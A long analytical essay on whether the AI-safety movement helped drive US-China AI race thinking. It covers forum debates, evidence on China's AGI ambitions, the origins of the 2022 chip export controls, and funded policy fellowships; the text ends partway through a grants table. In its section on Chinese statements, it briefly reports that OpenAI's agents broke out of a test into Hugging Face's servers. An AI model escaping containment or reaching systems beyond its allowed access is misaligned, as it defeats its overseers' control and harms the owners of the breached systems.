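On 19 November 2024, the day the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its AGI programme, Ben_West wrote on the EA Forum that he used to find it "a bit silly and self important" to worry that talking about AI's power might start an arms race, because he thought defence leaders were not going to listen to "random internet charity nerds". Aschenbrenner's essays had convinced him that defence leaders were listening.

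Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said that the harm from Aschenbrenner's essays might outweigh all the good that effective altruism had ever done. Another member of the movement had spent the day in tears and asked how "we" could have started an arms race. Others rejected the "we". One pointed out that Aschenbrenner now ran an investment firm, that he no longer seemed to call himself an effective altruist, and that many effective altruists had criticised him. David Mathers thought Aschenbrenner plainly belonged to the movement, or had until very recently, because he had helped to run the FTX Future Fund, but did not think this made the movement responsible for everything he did.

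Two members checked the Commission's report. Mathers searched it and did not find Aschenbrenner's name. Dickens found only one organisation close to effective altruism, CSET, among those who had testified. He skimmed its two submissions, which did not clearly encourage a race. He reasoned that most people working on AI safety thought arms races were bad, so the Commission had either not listened to effective altruists or heard only what it wanted to hear.

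Habryka doubted that most of them did. He had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years and that some leaders "basically agreed with the China part" of *Situational Awareness*. He called this rumour and was about 50% confident in it. He was about 80% confident that Anthropic had used the need to beat China as a main justification for building more capable models. He concluded that the movement was at least somewhat responsible.

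A member using the name Dicentra recalled, by contrast, that CSET's staff had thought false fears were making an arms race more likely, so in its early years the centre published research showing that China was less advanced in AI than Washington believed. Habryka agreed that Toner had worked to calm such fears, but he saw the chip controls as a central example of hawkishness. Dicentra thought the controls' effect was ambiguous, since they held China back without speeding up American AI.

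Another member, AGB, thought opinion had simply changed, and that "we need to beat China" had been the usual view among the effective altruists he knew until about the time ChatGPT appeared. He quoted an August 2022 post in which Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. Alexander went on to concede that an agreement with China might be easier than making superintelligence safe. But AGB thought an ordinary policy adviser could read the post and reach the same conclusion as the Commission, and Dickens accepted that a politician might miss the concession.

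Safety advocates did not invent the race framing. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, defending Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The case that safety advocates are partly responsible is stronger for chip controls. The Cairo Review traces the controls to two main sources. One is the idea of governing AI through compute, which people worried about AI risk had helped to develop.

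In another forum discussion of the Commission's report, a critic made the broader accusation that the safety movement had always told people superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it should not be surprised that some of them decided to build it first. One member asked in reply whether he was supposed to lie. Warnings about powerful AI will always tempt someone to build it, and advocates could have avoided that only by keeping quiet. But they did not have to add that China must not get there first, which Amodei and Aschenbrenner chose to say because they believed it.

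Habryka guessed that people who came to Washington believing both that AI would be extremely powerful and that there was no hurry to beat China found that this combination was poorly received, and gradually became more hawkish. He wanted Jason Matheny of RAND and senior people at Open Philanthropy to say publicly where they stood.

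## Whether China is racing toward AGI

Much of the disagreement among safety advocates is about whether China is in fact racing toward AGI. ÓhÉigeartaigh saw little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, while Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. Both could be right, because a government can want to lead in AI without trying to reach AGI first.

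People who say that China is racing may mean that Chinese companies want to build AGI, that the Chinese state has a programme to build it before the United States does, or that the two countries compete in AI generally, as they do in cars and telecoms. These claims need different evidence, and only a state programme would fit Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a racing country. People in Washington often conflate them. In a September 2026 essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei warned that "CCP-associated projects" would pull ahead if American laboratories slowed down too much, a phrase that could cover a start-up selling chatbots or a secret military laboratory.

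### Companies that want AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer. Their engineers are capable of pursuing it. Chan told Congress that distillation cannot fully explain how close Chinese models are to American ones, because copying improves a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. DeepSeek, for example, reduced the computing and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a text to one another, and other Chinese laboratories adopted its method.

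Chinese companies have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, while OpenAI has received $13 billion from Microsoft. Qian adds that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

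These figures are weak evidence about what the companies want. Chan attributes the gap to American export controls and a shortage of capital, and a company that lacks chips and money may want AGI as badly as one that has both. The figures suggest, though, that Chinese companies would struggle to reach AGI first. Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if compute alone decided the outcome.

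It is also unclear whether Chinese companies mean the same thing by AGI as OpenAI does. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology useful in many industries more than a machine that surpasses people. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that training ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that in China he rarely sees the American idea that one laboratory will cross a threshold and begin a new era for humanity.

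### A state programme for AGI

The best evidence that the Chinese state is not racing toward AGI is the policy it has written for its own officials to carry out. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive plan for China's national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread a technology through the economy, and its most urgent goals are to raise growth and cope with demographic change. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies a country can fall behind in using but not ones that any country wins.

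People who think the state is racing usually start with the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan is ambitious, but it covers AI as a whole rather than AGI in particular, and Chan describes it as a way of getting AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Xi Jinping's Politburo study session of April 2025 is harder to interpret. According to the official account, Xi called for self-reliance and for a "whole-nation system", the Party's term for concentrating state resources on a priority, to master advanced chips and basic software. He also told officials to keep AI development focused on applications.

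China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the government will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. The Chinese term is also ambiguous, which makes the clause weaker evidence of a race. The plan's language on chips is more urgent. According to Chan, officials promised in it to take "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors.

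Chan calls the chip effort "Manhattan Project-like", and it has had results. Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. An official who fears a race could argue that this is the first stage of a crash programme for AGI, since chips are its main ingredient, and that may turn out to be true. But Beijing turned away Nvidia's H20, which a government would hardly have done if it expected AGI within two or three years and thought the winner would dominate for good. Rejecting the chip makes more sense for a country preparing to compete for decades.

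The Chinese government has also not tried to gather the country's AI chips into one project. According to Transformer, any serious state effort to build AGI in Silicon Valley's sense would require this. But if Zhu and Yao are right about the physical world, a state programme might look quite different. In December 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's report *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, China's industry ministry said it would support research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings behave. So the state does fund research that could lead to general AI, but nothing in the public record suggests the money or urgency of a crash programme.

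In June 2026, the scholar Yang Jianlei published an essay in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a set of articles on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Yang insists that AI is a tool of production with no mind of its own, and warns that treating it as a kind of living thing could lead to strategic misjudgement. He admits that foreigners still control the supply of high-end training chips and that China has been better at following than at inventing. He wants the country to give up the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity, and to use the whole-nation system to support long-term basic research. Yang is fairly open that he wants China to take the lead in AI, but his plan relies more on Chinese factories and data than on the size of training runs. He is an invited contributor, so his essay shows which views the Party press welcomes but does not commit the government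 to them.

### Competition in AI generally

Few people dispute that China and the United States compete in AI. Chan says China is running several races at once, in model efficiency, in adoption, and in putting AI into machines. Developers now download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is also a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. China's industry ministry says over 30% of large industrial firms now use AI.

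The rivalry is also military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster, so that it can act before its opponents. Anthropic reports that Chinese strategists see "intelligentization", or building AI into the armed forces, as the way to catch up with the American military and overtake it. American officials have good reason to worry about this even if nobody ever builds AGI.

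People can go wrong by treating a Chinese advantage in one kind of competition as evidence about another. Qian, who studies China at the research organisation GovAI, thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for usable capabilities. One of her examples is electricity, which Aschenbrenner also used. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips. Another example is talent. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although commentators tend to notice the few famous ones who returned to China.

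The small gap between Chinese and American models is better evidence, because it measures what Chinese laboratories have done, but it does not show what the laboratories or the state are trying to do. One would expect capable companies that want customers, read American research and sometimes copy American models to be seven months behind, whether or not the state has told them to hurry.

### Chinese statements since July 2026

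American talk of a race grew louder with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If such talk also pushes Beijing to race, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Werner fear, Chinese officials should by now have begun to speak about AGI with more urgency.

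Chinese officials and party media have mostly spoken about AI's risks rather than about reaching AGI first. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on Qiushi's website, Zhong (2026) treated loss of control as a real danger and blamed the American habit of letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong also repeated four points from Xi's speech at that month's World AI Conference, which were about openness, keeping AI safe and controllable, respect among civilisations, and global governance, not about reaching AGI first.

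Officials were less receptive when the warnings came from American companies. In September, Beijing dismissed what it called "fearmongering" from Silicon Valley, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke. She thinks the government's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported a day earlier that Chinese policymakers had also been preparing for some of the same risks of losing control of AI.

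In mid-November, Qiushi warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post cautions that the article doesn't call for a slowdown and that some readers take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. In February, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already argued in a People's Daily interview for going slowly on superintelligence, as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) recorded.

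Few officials draw Zeng's conclusion. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum shortly afterwards that development comes first. *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a sia.ru article relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that he wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gao refused to slow down but did not say that China must get anywhere before the United States, though American readers could easily hear his position as a declaration of a race. It is close to what many American officials say about regulation at home.

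Chinese companies' ambitions have moved further than the state's. In the autumn of 2026 Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". The LessWrong post reports an impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That may change, since a laboratory that gets a model to train its successor is already working on the first step of the intelligence explosion. American race talk is hard to blame for the companies' shift, because American laboratories had been using models to build models for months, and their Chinese competitors would have adopted any technique that worked.

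Official publicity also links the companies more closely to the state than it used to. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, described Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team". Governments like to claim successes, but articles like this would make it easier for American officials to treat every Chinese laboratory as an arm of the state.

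Searching Chinese documents for the word "superintelligence" will now be a less useful way to judge whether China is racing toward AGI, because Chinese officials who use the term may mean ordinary AI, such as factory software. After the September summit, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected "the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

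### Evidence that would settle the question

Secrecy would be the most telling sign that China is racing toward AGI. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Rendall and colleagues do not yet find the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI. The clearest example of openness is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was the largest open model in the world when it was released and which anyone, including the Pentagon, can download. A government that thought the first country to reach AGI would rule the rest would hardly allow that. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. This might be the start of such secrecy, but companies may also stop giving their product away because they need revenue.

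Other signs would be an order to hand over chips to a single project, leading researchers who disappear from conferences and stop publishing, or a very large data centre that no company admits to owning. Any one of these could have another explanation, but several together would be hard to explain without a state programme. Harithas, for example, expects Beijing to pool chips simply because it has too few. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence that there is no such programme, because Beijing decides what the public sees and American intelligence agencies have not published whatever they know.

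The present evidence therefore counts against some American policies more than others. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Party would recognise the importance of AGI later, so he could still be right even though it has not done so by 2026. But the evidence does weaken the case for starting a crash programme now to beat a Chinese one. Amodei's case for chip controls requires only that Chinese companies are close behind, which they are, and that the Party could take over their work once it saw the value, which nobody who studies Chinese companies would rule out.

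## Who brought the China race into US AI policy, 2017–2022

Americans began to talk about an AI race with China in 2017, when there was even less evidence than there is now that China was racing toward AGI. Technology executives, defence contractors and Pentagon officials started this talk, and most of them meant a contest over business or weapons. People linked to the AI safety movement did not join in until 2019, and their main contribution was to help turn a general worry about China into a specific policy on chips.

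### Companies, contractors and a commission

China's State Council published its AI plan in July 2017. One of the first American responses was an article in The Atlantic sponsored by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the Pentagon, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. The sponsors described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and, according to Transformer, thought the contest would matter at least as much as the space race.

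Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation in April 2018, independently of the AI safety movement. Senators were questioning him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kind of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook's biggest problems*, he accepted that companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but said they still had to be able to innovate or they would fall behind "Chinese competitors and others around the world". His version of the argument was milder than later ones because he asked for a balance and named China only as an example.

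OpenAI was the first to frame the race with China as a race to AGI. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, retold in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Sam Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials from 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He argued that OpenAI could keep pace only with billions of dollars from the government. When officials asked for his source, he said, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, according to Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

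OpenAI was hard to classify at the time. It was a non-profit laboratory that promised to develop AGI for everyone's benefit, and some of its staff were clearly safety advocates. Dario Amodei, who worked there, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", according to The Cairo Review. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's executives liked a "countries plan" to play world leaders off against one another. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* reports that they dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI says the discussions were about encouraging cooperation between nations.

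Seven years before Aschenbrenner predicted a Chinese crash programme, Altman reportedly told officials that one already existed. There is no sign that his claim changed policy, and OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft rather than the government.

The Pentagon and its suppliers had more success with a version of the race argument that did not mention AGI. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military on AI. Palantir and Alexandr Wang's Scale AI pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget on the same grounds. The department's request for AI rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. Both companies stood to gain from the larger budget, but their claims about Chinese military spending could still be correct.

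The most influential early body was the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended controls on chipmaking equipment, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, and closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI companies. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

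Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, was running a new think tank that the safety movement's main funder had paid for. The commission and the safety advocates had members in common before either group reached the White House, so their influence cannot be cleanly separated.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The think tank was Georgetown University's CSET. Muehlhauser (2019) announced its launch on 28 February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years to start, then $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, about $102 million in all. By then it had two other funders, according to *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* in The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, but Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of its money.

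Open Philanthropy's reasons for the first grant were close to the opposite of the race framing. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that national security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. The foundation feared that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make the risks from AI much worse, including the risk of an arms race. It took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. It also worried that CSET might draw the government into AI too early by linking AI with security, but trusted CSET's staff to be careful.

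The foundation chose people security officials would listen to. Matheny had run the research agency of the US intelligence community, and before that had studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. William Hannas had been a leading China analyst for the CIA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Security officials were bound to ask this team about China, regardless of what its funder wanted them to learn about accidents.

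Some of CSET's early research showed that China was less advanced in AI than Washington believed, and this is the work the centre's defenders remember. But its staff also wrote a series of papers recommending controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at the Oxford institute, wrote one in February 2020. Saif Khan wrote several, and Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra also contributed. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to seek controls on chipmaking equipment jointly with allies.

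An analyst could sincerely try to calm Washington's fears about Chinese AI and recommend export controls in the same month. If China could not yet make advanced chips without foreign machines, there was less reason to panic about its AI, and there was also a way to hold it back. Khan told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help "ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips". In the same testimony he said the United States should look for ways to work with China and "avoid races to the bottom".

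Officials could act immediately on the advice about chips, but they had no obvious way to act on the warning against chasing superiority. By September 2022 Jake Sullivan was arguing for the opposite. He said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", which went further than even Schmidt's commission had asked. Former CSET staff were helping to write this policy, three and a half years after Open Philanthropy had paid for advice against such an approach.

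### From Georgetown to the October 2022 rule

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, is the fullest account of how the controls came about. By 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny had all joined the Biden administration, in the National Security Council or the White House science office. So had Chris McGuire, who had led research at Schmidt's commission. The incoming administration told them to start work during the transition on controls for chipmaking equipment. With Sullivan's support they drew up a plan, then extended it to AI chips.

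Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy. He got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate, and a former Commerce official said the team "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" in using existing law. At a 2021 Christmas party, Sullivan already spoke of the China measures as planned and asked why the United States would not do the same to Russia. Biden signed off by early 2022. He wanted the controls kept narrow, but told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China overall.

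The timing depended on events outside the White House. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. One former official said this created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way. That month the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its best chips to China. The full rule followed on 7 October.

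Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the rule three weeks later in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). It had four main parts:

- Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers, and the bureau would normally refuse one.
- The same restriction covered chips made abroad with American technology or software, so Taiwan's TSMC could no longer make such a chip for a Chinese designer.
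- Chinese factories could not buy the tools for making advanced processors and memory chips, or the parts they would need to build those tools themselves.
- Americans could not help to run the advanced production lines.

China could still make older chips for products such as washing machines. Transformer also lists model weights, the files that contain a trained model, among the items the 2022 controls covered, but Estevez mentioned only hardware, the software used to make it, and people.

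Gregory Allen of CSIS called the rule a "genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The rule did not require any American company to test a model, report a danger or slow down. Some advocates had hoped the China argument would persuade policymakers to consider caution, but the rule, the largest AI policy of the Biden administration's first two years, addressed only China.

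### The officials' stated motives

Estevez said in October 2022 that the bureau's actions were "purely about national security". He said the chips could go into better sensors, radar and precision-guided weapons, and that China was already using AI to suppress its own population. The bureau warned in the rule that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also argued, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, that China's policy of merging its military and civilian industries made it hard to tell who would end up using a chip. Neither he nor the rule gave AGI or loss of control as a reason.

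Officials might have had reasons that they left out of a legal document. This is most likely true of Matheny, who had called human survival the most important topic he could think of. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner, for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), that throughout his career he had worked for American leadership in AI, ahead of China, and for technology that was "safe, secure, and trustworthy". He mentioned beating China first and seems to see no conflict between the two aims. Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI would confer military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender, but he said this in 2025, after ChatGPT had changed how Washington talked about AI.

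Transformer says the Biden policy was partly driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That is doubtful for the October 2022 rule, because Transformer also dates the spread of those ideas among officials to the months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The release came nearly eight weeks after the rule and most of a year after Biden had approved it. The belief may have led officials to keep the controls in place and tighten them later. For 2022, the public evidence supports the older and more ordinary motive of keeping advanced technology from a rival's army.

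Critics say safety advocates wrote the policy. Jacobin says the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET, because officials well placed to write them had argued for something similar while working there. The Cairo Review says former CSET officials drove the controls and heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to a few people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, naming Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. The Wire China's interviews mostly support this part of the story. The policy these people recommended at Georgetown is recognisably the one they later wrote.

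The evidence doesn't show that CSET directed the rule. Its former staff answered to Sullivan and the president, and the transition team had told them to work on chip equipment. Accounts also disagree about who the rule's main author was. Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects, and former officials told The Wire China it was Chhabra. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022), written ten days after the rule, named Sullivan, who never worked at CSET.

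Personnel documents that the Washington Examiner obtained show that Matheny served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, so he had left by the time the rule appeared. They also show that he hired Buchanan to help with AI policy under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his White House work.

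The Examiner also points to a possible financial motive, because Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic in early 2021 and Anthropic later supported the controls. The dates make this a weak theory. CSET's staff were already recommending chip controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and the letter the newspaper cites dates from 2025. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. That seems the best description of what happened here, although Moskovitz and Tuna still had more influence than most citizens over which experts were available to the White House.

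### Whether the controls would have come anyway

Much of the policy was in place before any of CSET's staff entered the White House. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before selling to a listed firm. That had little effect, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and used it to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

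McGuire told The Wire China that the commission's staff saw that the United States controlled a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that Trump had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". The Cairo Review regards this as one of the controls' two main sources, along with the idea of governing AI through compute. Republicans in Congress welcomed the October rule and asked for more. A Biden administration without Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra or Khan would still have had the legal tools, the commission's recommendation and a president who wanted to be tough on China. It would very likely have tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in some form.

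It is less certain that officials without CSET's background would have banned AI chips. The transition team asked for controls on equipment, and the staff added chips later. Earlier administrations had used the foreign direct product rule against a named company, and this one used it against a whole country for a class of chip. Doug O'Laughlin of SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, said one of the biggest surprises was that American companies would not be selling AI chips to China at all. Other officials might well have chosen a longer list of banned companies, the method the government already knew.

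Technical knowledge also mattered. The early Huawei measures failed partly because the people who wrote them misjudged what the measures would stop. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider, Matheny repeated the Washington saying that "personnel is policy" and said that most of the variation in how projects turn out comes from the people who work on them.

Two later episodes also suggest that the Commerce Department, left to itself, would have set looser limits in 2022. When officials revised the controls in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, which the company had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. The White House and the other departments refused. In 2025, after the second Trump administration had cut the National Security Council's staff, the president allowed sales of the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.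 Neither case proves what would have happened in 2022, and Trump might have made the H20 deal even with a full staff, since he was also negotiating with Beijing over trade.

On this evidence, safety-linked officials bear a large share of the responsibility for the controls on AI chips, but much less for the race framing behind them. Of these officials, only Matheny fits the definition of a safety advocate. The others had worked for a think tank funded by AI safety donors, and nothing Buchanan or Estevez has said in public suggests that they restricted chips because they feared losing control of AI.

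Government papers could settle more of this. The instruction from the winter of 2020–21 would show who first asked for controls and why. Dated drafts of the rule would show when AI chips entered the plan and whose idea that was. The memos to Biden would show whether anyone mentioned AGI to him. The critics' case would be much stronger if the staff were writing about AGI in private while the bureau wrote publicly about weapons.

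The public rulemaking process left few records. The bureau issued the controls as an interim final rule, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), and such rules can take effect before an agency has considered any comments. Kevin Wolf, an export control specialist who joined CSET in 2022, told Congress in February 2023 that the bureau had chosen its legal basis so that it would not have to ask for comments first. Journalists can already request papers from the Commerce Department and the White House science office. The public cannot request the National Security Council's files, which are presidential records, until January 2030, and many will still be classified then.

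## What funded fellows and think tanks did in Washington

The former CSET staff who helped write the October 2022 chip controls were government officials at the time. By the summer of 2022, Open Philanthropy had also begun paying specialists to work in government offices, so the offices did not have to put them on the payroll. Most of them came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which now has more than 100 fellows and alumni. Grant pages and press reports show who paid them, but it is much harder to tell what they changed.

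### From a grant to a permanent job

Remco Zwetsloot had the idea for the fellowship in 2019, while he was recruiting staff for CSET. He kept meeting people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that hiring them seemed risky, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship in 2022 and housed it until Zwetsloot could set up a separate non-profit, Horizon.

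Horizon described the fellowship in its call for the 2027 class, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). From January to March, the people it selects train part-time in how the government works and how to write policy memos. In April and May they approach the offices where they would like to work, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most choose among several offers. Horizon pays them from the day they start, but the host organisation directs their work. Most stay for a year and may get a second term. Junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, stay for six months.

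The fellowship pays well by the standards of junior government jobs. The base salary was $105,000 in 2023 and will be $130,000 for the 2027 class, with at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he did not want the pay to be high enough to attract people who would turn down a government salary afterwards.

Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. For a rough comparison, TechCongress, an older programme, has placed technologists in congressional offices for more than a decade. By the end of 2025, 35 of its first 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). About two-thirds of its graduates have gone into public service or non-profits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Horizon's higher figure includes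 jobs at think tanks, and Horizon looks for people who already want a career in public service. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy, but thought it too early to be confident about the fellowship's effect on careers.

Congressional offices accept fellows because they have few experts of their own. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI. An office without an expert relies more on companies for advice. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A fellow who can tell a senator which company claims to distrust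 could therefore have considerable influence, even in a junior post.

That influence may have limits. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow who worked in the House Speaker's office, told Roll Call that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority matter more than good ideas. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department, so fellowships other than Horizon's can also lead to government jobs.

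### How outsiders can lawfully pay

Georgetown lent Ben Buchanan to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which is meant to help the government fill posts that need scarce skills. The lending organisation usually keeps paying the person's salary and benefits. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Act also allows non-profits such as Horizon to pay fellows who work in Congress.

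Taxpayers sometimes end up covering the cost, as they did with Buchanan's pay. Horizon pays its fellows with money from donors, so an office can get help with AI or biosecurity for free. If it wants help with housing, it has to find another fellowship or hire someone. Donors can influence which subjects Congress has experts on without telling any fellow what to think.

Funded fellows worked in Washington before the AI safety movement took an interest in the practice. TechCongress copied a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings health professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the Act to hire AI experts.

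### Grants and placements

The table lists the main grants from Open Philanthropy or its two principal donors to the Washington organisations most often named in this argument.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 and 2021 | $97 million | To start and run a think tank on technology and security |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Several grants, one of them in 2020 | Not given by Politico | To study dangers from advanced AI |
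| Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | To pay the first class of fellows |
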